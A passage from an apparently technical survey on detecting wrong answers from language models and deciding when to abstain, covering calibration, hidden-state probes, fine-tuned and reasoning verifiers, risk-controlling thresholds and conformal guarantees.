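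*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a model too simple to represent the true probabilities. In a version for detectors, half the answers are right, and the detector sees a single number x for each. For wrong answers x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and for right answers between −1 and 3. Every answer with x below −1 is therefore wrong, every answer with x above 1 is right, and an answer in between has a one-half chance of being right. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. The best such curve is about σ(1.45x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At x = 0.9 it gives a score of 0.79, although only half of the answers there are right.

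Błasiok and colleagues also prove a result whose condition is easier to meet. A detector is close to calibrated if no gentle adjustment of its scores would lower the loss by much. A deep network can make such adjustments in its own layers, which may explain why large networks are often well calibrated. Because a logistic regression can't make them, developers often fit a correction curve to its scores on held-out answers.

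### Scoring the question or the answer

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied two kinds of prediction with models of up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) scores a given answer, while P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability, estimated from the question alone, that the model will answer correctly.

When the P(True) prompt contained no worked examples, most scores were close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding worked examples improved calibration more than ranking. Showing the model five sampled answers before asking about one of them also improved performance on short-answer tasks, but helped less with computer programs and long mathematical solutions. Models of every size classified answers from small models more accurately than answers from large ones, so a generator's mistakes may become harder to detect as it improves.

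P(IK), unlike P(True), required training. Kadavath and colleagues added a scalar head to the language model and fine-tuned the whole model on questions labeled by whether its sampled answers were correct. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.864 at separating questions the model usually got right from the rest. They then tested it on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on four kinds of task.

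| Test task | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |

The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well, but its Brier score on them was more than four times that of the version trained on all four tasks. On LAMBADA it gave nearly every question a low score, so its ranking and calibration were both poor. More varied training data largely fixed both problems, at least on tasks that the new data covered.

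P(IK) also depends on other text in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the model only on questions without added text.

There is an exact limit to how well a question-only score can predict the label of a single answer. If the generator's success rate on a question is p, even the ideal score, p itself, has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.22 when p is two thirds. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, prove the general version:

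expected Brier score against single answers = Brier score against success rates + average of p(1 − p)

The last term is zero only if, for each question, the generator either always succeeds or always fails. A detector that also reads the answer can do better than this limit because it can give different scores to different answers to the same question.

The success rate is the better target, however, for planning how many attempts to make. Yang and colleagues predicted the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a mathematics problem would succeed. With Qwen3-8B as the generator, a probe trained on success rates had a mean squared error of 0.013, compared with 0.154 for a prediction based on the true label of one sampled answer.

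In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answer improves a probe's predictions on a current small model, Qwen 3.5 4B. They trained one probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and another on the state at the last token of the answer. AUROC rose from 0.63 before the answer to 0.83 after it on MedQA, a set of clinical exam questions, and from 0.81 to 0.92 on BBH, a set of general reasoning tasks. A classifier that read only the question's text scored 0.53 on MedQA and 0.74 on BBH. The wording of a reasoning problem therefore indicates much of its difficulty, whereas success on a clinical question depends more on which facts the model has learned.

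A question-only score is still useful when it avoids a resource-intensive attempt. On a server with four sizes of one model, Alkiek and colleagues used this score to skip sizes that would probably fail. Removing this step lowered accuracy on MedQA by 6.3 percentage points at a similar speed. On a single device, where the model could answer directly or reason first, the settings that did best on their development data never skipped the direct answer. The question-only probe was too weak on the medical questions to justify reasoning, which used eight times the resources.

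### Probes on hidden states

A linear probe is a logistic regression on a hidden state h:

score = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b are the only trained parameters, so a probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters. When w · h + b is 0, the score is 0.5, and when it is 2, the score is 0.88. The generator already computes h while it answers, so the probe adds only one dot product, and Alkiek and colleagues report no measurable delay.

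The developer has to choose which layer and token to read. Alkiek and colleagues cite earlier work by Orgad and colleagues that found the signal concentrated in the tokens of the answer itself. *You Only Think Once* (2026) reads a middle layer there, in a model that takes both images and text, and appends seven numbers that describe the token probabilities. They include the average and lowest log-probability in the answer and the entropy at its first token. With c for these seven numbers, the probe is

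score = σ(w · [h; c] + b)

This lets the probe correct the generator's own confidence with information from the hidden state, and it still adds no forward pass.

A simple probe can work better than a more flexible one. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared logistic regression with small neural networks on five open-weight models, using 600 training examples per subject. Logistic regression had the lowest calibration error before and after the model solved the problem, and the neural networks did substantially worse in every subject. The most likely cause is overfitting, which agrees with Wu and Wei's finding that a larger probe is better only when labels are plentiful.

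A developer can't use a probe on a generator that runs behind another company's interface if the interface doesn't expose hidden states, and such interfaces do not. A more basic limitation is that a probe can't change the hidden states, which the generator's training shaped for predicting text. They may encode the topic of a question clearly but the correctness of the answer only faintly.

### Fine-tuning a model to answer "is this correct?"

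Fine-tuning removes that limitation by changing the hidden states themselves. The developer gives a language model the question, the proposed answer and a prompt such as "Is this answer correct?", then trains it to predict "True" or "False". The score uses only the logits of those two tokens, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities:

score = P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)] = σ(z_True − z_False)

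In a standard language model, each token's logit is the dot product of the final hidden state h and a fixed vector u for that token. The difference z_True − z_False is therefore (u_True − u_False) · h, so a True/False score is in effect a linear probe whose direction comes from pretraining. If fine-tuning leaves the output vectors unchanged, it can improve the score only by changing h.

Most developers do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

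W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, usually small, such as 8, and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 means training 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. The developer can store the adapter separately and switch it off when the model is generating answers.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested whether changing the hidden states is worth the effort. They used six models, namely LLaMA-2 in two sizes, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. From 16 existing datasets they drew about 20,000 questions, collected the models' answers and graded them. They then trained three detectors:

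1. A small neural network on the last layer of the frozen model.
2. The same network, with LoRA adapters added to the model beneath it.
3. A LoRA-adapted model that answers a prompt about correctness by choosing between two tokens, "i" for no and "ii" for yes.

On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the detector trained on the frozen model's features beat untrained confidence scores. When Kapoor and colleagues removed the answer choices and the models had to write their own answers, good performance required LoRA, and the version with a prompt worked well. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat the untrained methods and were almost as useful as 20,000, with smaller gains after about 5,000. Each training run took about one to three days of GPU time in total, split across four GPUs.

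When training the LoRA detectors, Kapoor and colleagues also penalized changes to the model's predictions of answer text. The penalty reduced average calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%, but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. Without this penalty, fine-tuning on correctness labels can therefore leave the probabilities badly calibrated while barely affecting the ranking.

They also tested what the detectors had learned. They kept each question and its correctness label but replaced the model's answer with an incorrect one. A detector trained on this data can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong, but not whether an answer fits its question. It did about as well as the detector on frozen features, and much worse than a LoRA detector trained on the real answers. Classifiers on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which contain nothing from the generator's internals, also did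 about as well as the frozen detector. Much of the frozen detector's performance could therefore have come from recognizing hard questions.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to probes, because Kapoor and colleagues read only the last layer, with a small neural network, and used models that are now old. Alkiek and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on Qwen 3.5 4B, fitting a logistic regression probe separately to the frozen and the fine-tuned hidden states. Fine-tuning still helped, mainly when there was an answer to evaluate. It raised the AUROC of the probe on the answer by 0.12 on MedQA, 0.09 on BBH and 0.06 on MedMCQA, another medical exam. The question-only probe gained at most 0.04.

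Kapoor and colleagues use separate weights for answering and scoring, which leaves the generator unchanged but requires another pass through a large model for each answer. Terven and colleagues' selector also uses separate weights for scoring. Alkiek and colleagues use the same fine-tuned weights for both, so scoring adds almost no computation, but the fine-tuning also changes the answers. In their tests, accuracy changed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

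*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) trains a LoRA adapter with cross-entropy to make the model predict a digit from 0 to 9 instead of "True" or "False". The score is the probability-weighted average of the digits, rescaled to between 0 and 1. In early experiments comparing the model's existing output layer with a newly trained confidence head, keeping the existing layer was crucial for an adapter to remain useful when moved to later versions of the model.

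### Scalar heads

A scalar head replaces the choice between two words with a single number. At token t it computes

scoreₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

A scalar head uses the same formula as a linear probe, but the developer trains it together with the network beneath it, so the hidden states adapt to the task. Because w starts out untrained, the head gives no useful scores until it is trained on labeled data, whereas a True/False prompt can work immediately. Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model state its chance of success as a percentage in words, but they saw no major advantage in early experiments and kept the head.

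The head can learn from the last token only or from every token. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) head produces a number at each position, but they trained it only at the end of the question. Its values at earlier positions are therefore a by-product, with no labels behind them. A head trained at every token, like the token-level verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, gives each position the label of the finished solution:

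loss = −(1/T) Σₜ [label × log scoreₜ + (1 − label) × log(1 − scoreₜ)]

for a solution of T tokens. Because early scores mostly reflect the success rate for the whole question, a system that only has to decide whether to release a finished answer should use the last score, which depends on all of the text.

The running scores are useful for stopping a failing attempt early. *You Only Think Once* does this with a linear "failure head", which is a probe by the definitions here because the model's other weights stay frozen. The head predicts at regular intervals during long reasoning whether continuing will produce a finished and correct answer. An attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure even if it was heading toward the right answer.

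A language model processes the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, so it can score all of them in one pass. A scalar head therefore takes about as much compute as a True/False model of the same size.

### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

A verifier that judges a solution in a single pass uses the same amount of computation per token whether the solution is a date or a page of algebra. A reasoning verifier can use more computation on a harder case by rederiving steps and substituting the result back into the problem before giving its verdict. Reasoning verifiers are hard to train mainly because the labels mark only whether a solution is correct, and good examples of written critiques are scarce.

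Reinforcement learning avoids the need for such examples. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, trained a verifier for competition mathematics this way:

1. Sample 16 solutions to each problem and label them by comparing the final answer with the reference.
2. Give the verifier a problem and one solution, and have it write its reasoning and a final verdict of 1 or 0.
3. Give a reward of +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not.
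4. Adjust the weights to make rewarded responses more likely, and repeat.

The reward does not depend on the reasoning itself. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to a model's verdicts about its own solutions.

Shi and Jin trained their verifier only on problems that had both right and wrong sampled solutions. When a problem's solutions are all right or all wrong, the verifier can earn the full reward by recognizing how hard the problem is, without finding any mistake. Including such problems made the verifier less accurate, and the gap grew as training continued.

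With the filter, accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and the responses grew longer during training. Taking the majority of 64 verdicts per solution raised accuracy to about 97.5%. Shi and Jin had used the 2024 problems to pick the final version of the verifier, so the 2025 competition is a fairer test. The majority verdict was right about 96% of the time on the 2025 problems. The generator solved 54.2% of them, so calling every solution correct would have scored about 54%. Each year's test had only 30 problems, although with 64 solutions to each.

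A verdict of 1 or 0 is a poor score for abstention because the reward only trains the verifier to judge whether a solution is more likely correct than not. Suppose that, after its reasoning, the verifier's evidence implies a probability p that the solution is correct. The expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for a verdict of "correct" and 1 − 2p for "incorrect". The verifier does best by answering "correct" whenever p is above 0.5, so a solution at 0.55 gets the same verdict as one at 0.99. Averaging many verdicts, as Shi and Jin also did, gives a graded score, but this score measures how often different lines of reasoning reach the same conclusion, and nothing in the reward makes it equal the probability of being correct. Taking more samples also doesn't correct mistakes that the verifier makes consistently.

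Changing the reward fixes the problem more directly. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trains a verifier that reads two solutions, reasons about them and rates each from 0 to 10. The reward is based on the binary cross-entropy between the rescaled ratings and the labels. By the earlier proof, expected reward is highest when the rescaled rating matches p, so training encourages the verifier to give a 6 when the evidence is weak.

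The other drawback of reasoning verifiers is that they need more computation. Suppose a question and answer together take 500 tokens and the verifier writes 5,000. A model that scores the answer in one pass processes 500 tokens in parallel. A reasoning verifier of the same size processes 5,500 and has to generate 5,000 of them one at a time. Sampling 64 verdicts for one answer would mean generating 320,000 tokens.

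### Learning from a teacher that sees the solution

Rewarding a verifier for its verdicts gives it little information about where a solution went wrong. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, get a richer signal from reference solutions. A model that misses a flaw in a solution can often locate it by comparing the solution with a correct one, since comparing two solutions is easier than solving the problem. They use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given the problem, the attempted solution and the reference solution, while the student is given only the problem and the attempt, as it will be in use.

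In each round of training, the student writes a critique and a verdict. At every token of that text, the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. The measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Wu and Raghunathan add a reward for correct verdicts, with weight λ:

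total loss = distance from the teacher + λ × verdict loss

It matters that the student writes the text. When Wu and Raghunathan instead trained the student to copy critiques written by the teacher, they saw no improvement. They attribute this to the student having no practice at continuing from its own text, so that once it departs from what the teacher would have written, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training.

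In a test of the verifier, the generator Qwen3-8B wrote a solution and, if the verifier rejected it, revised it using the critique, for up to 20 rounds. On mathematics problems that the generator rarely solved, the final success rate was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems it had failed in all 32 initial attempts, the rate reached 5.5%, up to twice the rate with an untrained verifier. The gains were much larger on science questions, where success on the corresponding hardest group rose from 2.1% to 21.0%.

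Training on verdicts alone helped only slightly in this setting, which seems to conflict with Shi and Jin's results. However, Shi and Jin counted correct verdicts, while Wu and Raghunathan counted solved problems. The training problems may also explain part of the difference. Wu and Raghunathan included problems that the generator had never solved. Shi and Jin removed such problems because the verifier can get them right by always rejecting.

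The loop's success is only indirect evidence that the verifier would be useful for abstention, because better critiques help the generator even if the verdicts are no more accurate. Wu and Raghunathan separated the two effects by replacing all verdicts with the true labels. Trained critiques still raised success by 3.2 percentage points over untrained ones, so some of the gain comes from advice, which a system that only withholds answers would not use. The verdicts also improved. At the same acceptance rate, the share of accepted solutions that were correct was three to five times higher with the trained verifier than with the untrained one.

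In one of their examples, a sequence starts with the numbers 1 to 2020, and each later term is the average of the previous 2020. The generator gave the limit as the plain average of the starting numbers, rounded down to 1010. The untrained verifier accepted this answer, but the trained verifier rejected it because repeated averaging leads to a different limit. The correct value is 1347.

The critiques are less reliable than the verdicts. In a problem about a slow watch, the trained verifier correctly rejected the solution, but its critique listed an elapsed time of 140 hours as an error and then gave 140 hours as the correct value. Someone using the critique to find the mistake would have looked in the wrong place.

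## From a score to a decision to abstain

Whether to release an answer depends on the detector's score and on how much harm a mistake would do. Terven and colleagues express the harm with a single number t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t, and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected payoff from releasing it is

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

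so releasing it pays exactly when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, so one mistake cancels the gains from almost six correct answers. An answer with a 90% chance of being correct has an expected payoff of 0.05, and the system should release it. At 80% the expected payoff is −0.05, and the system should abstain.

An operator who knows the gain from a correct answer and the loss from a wrong one can calculate the threshold t by dividing the loss by the sum of the two. If a correct answer is worth $1.50 and a wrong one costs $8.50, then t = 8.50/(1.50 + 8.50) = 0.85.

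### Turning scores into probabilities

The release rule compares t with a probability, so it leads to bad decisions if the detector's scores are too high or too low. Developers usually correct this by fitting a curve that converts scores into probabilities. They fit it on labeled answers that the detector was not trained on, because detectors tend to be overconfident about their training data.

Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

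probability = σ(αz + β)

Here z is the detector's output before it becomes a number between 0 and 1. In a True/False detector, z is the True logit minus the False logit. The developer chooses α and β to minimize cross-entropy on the held-out answers. An α below 1 makes the scores less extreme, and β shifts them all up or down. Suppose the fit gives α = 0.5 and β = −1. An answer with z = 3 has a raw score of 0.95, but its calibrated probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62. For a calibrated probability of 0.85, an answer would need a raw score of about 0.996.

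Platt scaling has only two parameters, which are easy to estimate, and Terven and colleagues used 500 labeled answers. But it assumes an S-shaped relation between score and accuracy, and the real relation may have a different shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises, and fits the best step function that meets this condition. Suppose four answers, in order of increasing score, have the labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means correct. The middle two are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression gives both their average, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The probabilities of 0 and 1 each rest on a single label, which is too little evidence for certainty, so the method is weak when data is scarce. Splines join several smooth curves end to end, which allows more shapes than Platt scaling and avoids the jumps of isotonic regression.

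None of these methods can fix a poor ranking. Platt scaling with a positive α, like any strictly increasing curve, keeps every pair of answers in the same order, so AUROC and the risk–coverage curve do not change. A spline also keeps the order if the developer constrains it to increase. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair, but it can give the same score to answers that had different scores before, and the system can then no longer rank them.

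In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026), a probe on Llama-3-8B gave a wrong answer to a question about p-values a score of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these scores to 0.795 and 0.249. The new scores are less extreme, but any threshold low enough to release the right answer also releases the wrong one.

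Mishra and colleagues studied four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They took 500 questions from MedQA, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite the pairs in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's own words, clinical notes and casual internet writing. They trained the probes on the textbook style. Calibration error, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and style, was 0.341 for the raw scores, 0.135 after Platt scaling and 0.234 after isotonic regression. They think isotonic regression overfitted the small calibration sets.

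Only one of the 16 combinations had a calibration error below 0.05, a common standard for good calibration. That standard is hard to meet with only about 100 test answers per combination. With 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated detector would show an error of about 0.1 by chance. The drop from 0.341 to 0.135 is too large to be noise, but some of the remaining error may be.

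### Choosing a threshold for a target risk

Operators often can't quantify the harm of a mistake. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving system that has to decide when to hand control back to the driver. Operators can instead set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both methods, neither of which needs calibrated scores.

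Suppose a developer has ten labeled answers and sorts them by score. Each row below shows the result of setting the threshold to release that answer and every answer above it.

| Score | Label | Coverage | Selective risk | Released errors as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.94 | 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.91 | 0 | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 0.88 | 1 | 40% | 25% | 10% |
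| 0.84 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.79 | 1 | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 1 | 70% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.62 | 0 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.45 | 1 | 90% | 22% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

For a target risk of 15%, the best choice is to release the seven answers that score 0.70 or more. A developer who needs only 50% coverage can raise the threshold to 0.84, but in this example that increases the risk to 20%. A stricter threshold can increase selective risk because it may remove correct answers and leave the errors in place.

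A target risk of 15% also differs from a release rule with t = 0.85, because the target lets very reliable answers make up for less reliable ones. Suppose a system has 100 answers that are each 99% likely to be correct and 50 that are each 75% likely. Releasing all 150 gives an expected risk of 9%, which meets the target. But each of the 50 weaker answers has an expected payoff of −0.10, so the release rule would withhold them.

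The larger problem is that ten answers are too few. One error in seven is a measured risk of 14%, but the 95% upper confidence limit on the true risk is 52%. Even that limit is too optimistic, because the developer picked the threshold after looking at the labels, and such a search tends to pick thresholds that did well on this sample by chance. A formal guarantee has to account for both the small sample and the search. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data but does not claim such a guarantee.

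### Guaranteeing the error rate among released answers

The simplest guarantee is for a threshold chosen in advance. If it releases m labeled answers and k of them are wrong, the upper limit on the true risk is the value b that solves

Σ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ, summing over j from 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true risk is b. The limit is therefore the risk at which a result this good would have probability δ. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ. To claim a risk below 5% with 95% confidence, the developer needs 0.95^m to be at most 0.05, which first happens at m = 59, where it equals 0.0485. The developer needs 93 released answers if one of them is wrong, and 124 if two are. Claiming a risk below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 released answers without an error.

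These numbers count only released answers. At 20% coverage, getting 59 of them takes about 295 labeled questions.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, applies this bound while searching for a threshold. It sorts the labeled answers by score, then uses binary search to find the threshold with the most coverage that keeps the upper limit on the error rate below the target. With 1,000 answers, the search tries ten thresholds, so each trial is allowed a δ/10 chance of a false claim to keep the total chance below δ. At δ = 0.05, this raises the number of error-free answers needed for a 5% risk from 59 to 104. They tested the method on an image classifier with about 5,000 labeled images and δ = 0.001. For all six targets between 1% and 6%, the error rate on separate test images stayed below the guaranteed limit.

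Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the search as a series of hypothesis tests:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. For each threshold, test the hypothesis that its true risk is above the target. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly at the target.
3. Keep the thresholds that pass, using a procedure that limits the chance of even one false pass to δ.

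The developer can then use any threshold that passed, normally the one with the most coverage. For the third step, the Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds, which makes each test very hard to pass when there are many candidates. Fixed-sequence testing instead tests each threshold at the full δ, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first failure. This is safe because it can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which has probability at most δ.

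The strictest thresholds, which are tested first, release so few answers that they fail for lack of data. For a 15% target with 95% confidence, a threshold must release at least 19 answers to pass, even with no errors, so none of the thresholds in the ten-answer table could pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore left out thresholds that released answers for fewer than 25 of their 5,000 calibration images.

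Learn-then-Test can also control several kinds of error at once, by requiring a threshold to pass a test for each. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it on a probe that predicts when a robot is about to fail. They limited both false alarms and failures that the probe missed or caught too late. A detector that never raises an alarm would meet a limit on false alarms alone.

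*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) separates wrong answers from answers to questions that have no valid answer, such as those with a false premise. Wagner used exact binomial bounds to limit each kind of error, on data held out from training and threshold tuning. The limits were 50% for wrong answers and 15% for answering unanswerable questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, a policy with a threshold on each of two scores met both limits while releasing 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. One score was not enough because the model's confidence in its answers barely distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones that it got wrong.

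The limit that the base rate sets on any detector also applies to these guarantees. If the base error rate is μ and the target is α, the share of questions withheld must be at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Even a detector that releases every correct answer can't have coverage above (1 − μ)/(1 − α), where μ is the model's error rate and α is the target error rate among released answers. This is because correct answers make up only 1 − μ of all answers but must make up at least 1 − α of those released. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applied this limit to eight datasets. On NQ Open, a set of real search questions, five open-weight models were wrong 80.4% of the time on average, so a 10% error target requires withholding at least 78.2% of answers. An operator can do this calculation before training any detector.

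### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, guarantee a different quantity, the chance that a question ends in a released error. Each question counts as 1 if the system releases a wrong answer, and 0 if it releases a correct answer or abstains. With n labeled questions, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

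(released errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The chance that the next question ends in a released error is then at most α. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next question as an error, the worst case. With 999 labeled questions and α = 5%, the threshold may release up to 49 errors.

In the ten-answer example, α = 20% allows one released error, because one error gives 2/11 (18%) and two give 3/11 (27%). The lowest listed score that meets this condition is 0.70. With ten questions, a target below 1/11 (9%) can be met only by withholding every answer.

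The method can search all thresholds without a correction because the number of released errors never rises as the threshold goes up. The last column of the table has this property. Selective risk can rise with the threshold, so controlling it requires a method such as Learn-then-Test.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so one particular set may give a threshold with a higher error rate. The binomial methods instead limit the chance of such a threshold to δ. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions with this stronger guarantee, but these versions need a larger safety margin.

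### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

The conformal guarantee can hold while many of the released answers are wrong. The two error rates are related by

selective risk = released errors as a share of all questions / coverage

A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets a conformal target of 5%, because only 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer. But a user who receives an answer has a 50% chance that it is wrong. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, call the conformal quantity an "un-normalized surrogate" of selective risk because it isn't divided by coverage.

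An operator who wants to limit the total number of mistakes should look at the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, while a user deciding how far to trust an answer should look at selective risk, the error rate among answered questions. A guarantee on the share of all questions should be reported with the coverage, so that readers can work out the selective risk.

### What the guarantees assume

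All these guarantees require the labeled questions to resemble the ones the system receives in use. Conformal abstention requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labeled questions and the new one is equally probable. The binomial methods assume independent draws from a single distribution, which are always exchangeable. Four sampled answers to one question are not independent, so a developer should use one answer per question when setting the threshold.

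Exchangeability fails when users start asking different kinds of questions, and can fail when the developer updates the generator. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the generator's base error rate exceeded the target, and the resulting error rate was still above the target in 14 of them. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, both limits held in every certified run on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the limit on false alarms held in only 40% to 86% of runs.

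A change in writing style can make a threshold useless. For Mishra and colleagues' probe on Llama-3-8B, the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' wording, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual writing. They picked each threshold on only 200 test answers, so the exact values are unreliable. The AUROC varied much less, from 0.68 to 0.81, so the probe could still rank answers within each style, but the same score meant something different in each.

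Lee and colleagues avoid the assumption by adjusting the threshold during use. After each released answer, the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the system shifts toward thresholds that have done well. One rating helps evaluate many thresholds, because if an answer with a score of 0.8 is wrong, every threshold at or below 0.8 would have released it. They prove that the expected number of errors beyond the target grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions, even if an adversary picks the questions. The excess per question therefore shrinks over time, but the system may exceed its target early on. The method also depends on users being able to recognize a wrong answer.

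Even when the questions are exchangeable, a guarantee covers only what the labels measure. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal abstention on models that turn questions into database queries. The standard labels count a query as correct if it returns the expected result on one sample database, which some wrong queries do by coincidence. When thresholds were set for a 10% chance of releasing an error, two database experts put the actual rates at 20.0% and 17.2% for two models. More calibration data labeled the same way would not have fixed this.

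The guarantees also apply only to the average over all questions. A system with a 5% risk overall might have a 2% risk on history and 20% on medicine, if few of its questions are medical. An operator who needs to limit the risk on medical questions has to test the system separately on enough labeled medical questions.

### What to do after a low score

When the score is too low, the system can say "I don't know", or it can spend more to find a better answer. It might sample again, ask a stronger model, pass the question to a person, or run tests on the answer. Suppose an action costs c per question and leads to a released answer for a share r of the withheld questions, with accuracy a. By the release rule, each of those answers has an average payoff of a − t. The action is therefore better than silence when

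r(a − t) > c

with c in the same units as the payoffs. In the earlier example, where a correct answer is worth $1.50 and a wrong one costs $8.50, one unit is $10. The invented figures below show how much each action could be worth at t = 0.85.

| Action | Share of withheld questions answered | Accuracy of those answers | Most worth paying per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample again | 20% | 95% | $0.20 |
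| Ask a stronger model | 60% | 93% | $0.48 |
| Ask a person | 100% | 97% | $1.20 |
| Run tests | 56% | 96.4% | $0.64 |

The developer has to measure r and a on withheld questions, because these are harder than average, often for people and stronger models too. A model that is 93% accurate overall may be right on only 70% of them. Releasing all its answers to these questions would be worse than abstaining at any price, and the model would help only if a detector could pick out its better answers.

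Sampling again requires no second system, only another run of the generator and the detector. It helps when the first answer was an unlucky draw, but not when the generator makes the same mistake in every sample. Agreement among samples is therefore weaker evidence than a match with a reliable outside source, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Each retry also gives the detector another chance to accept a wrong answer, so a threshold set on first attempts may be too low. The developer should set it on the results of the whole procedure, including retries.

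A system that can pass questions to good reviewers should abstain more often than one that can only stay silent. If a review costs $0.50, passing a question on has a net value of $0.70, or 0.07 units. Releasing the generator's answer has to be worth more than that, so p must exceed 0.92 instead of 0.85. In general, if the alternative to releasing an answer has a positive net value of v units, the threshold rises from t to t + v.

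Tests do not produce a new answer but give more evidence about the existing one. Suppose a withheld program is correct with probability p, the tests pass a share u of correct programs and a share w of wrong ones, and the system releases whatever passes. Running the tests is worthwhile when

pu(1 − t) − (1 − p)wt > c

The table's figures come from p = 0.6, u = 0.9 and w = 0.05, which make the left side 0.064, or $0.64. If the tests passed 30% of wrong programs, only 82% of passing programs would be correct. The left side would then be negative, so the system should not release a program just because it passed. Liu and colleagues' results show that this can happen with real tests. Their stricter check ran each query on several databases, but the experts still judged 17.7% of one model's passing queries and 15.1% of the other's to be wrong. At t = 0.85, passing this check would not by itself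 justify releasing a query.

A low score can also change the form of the reply. Wagner used a probe to find questions that probably rested on a false premise, and told the model to check the premise only for those. When he gave the same instruction for every question, the model challenged sound and false premises alike. Limiting it to the flagged questions tripled the share of challenges that were justified. For long answers, the system can remove the doubtful claims and release the rest instead of withholding the whole answer. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Mohri and Hashimoto that does this with a guaranteed probability that everything left is factual.

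## How much is gained by abstaining

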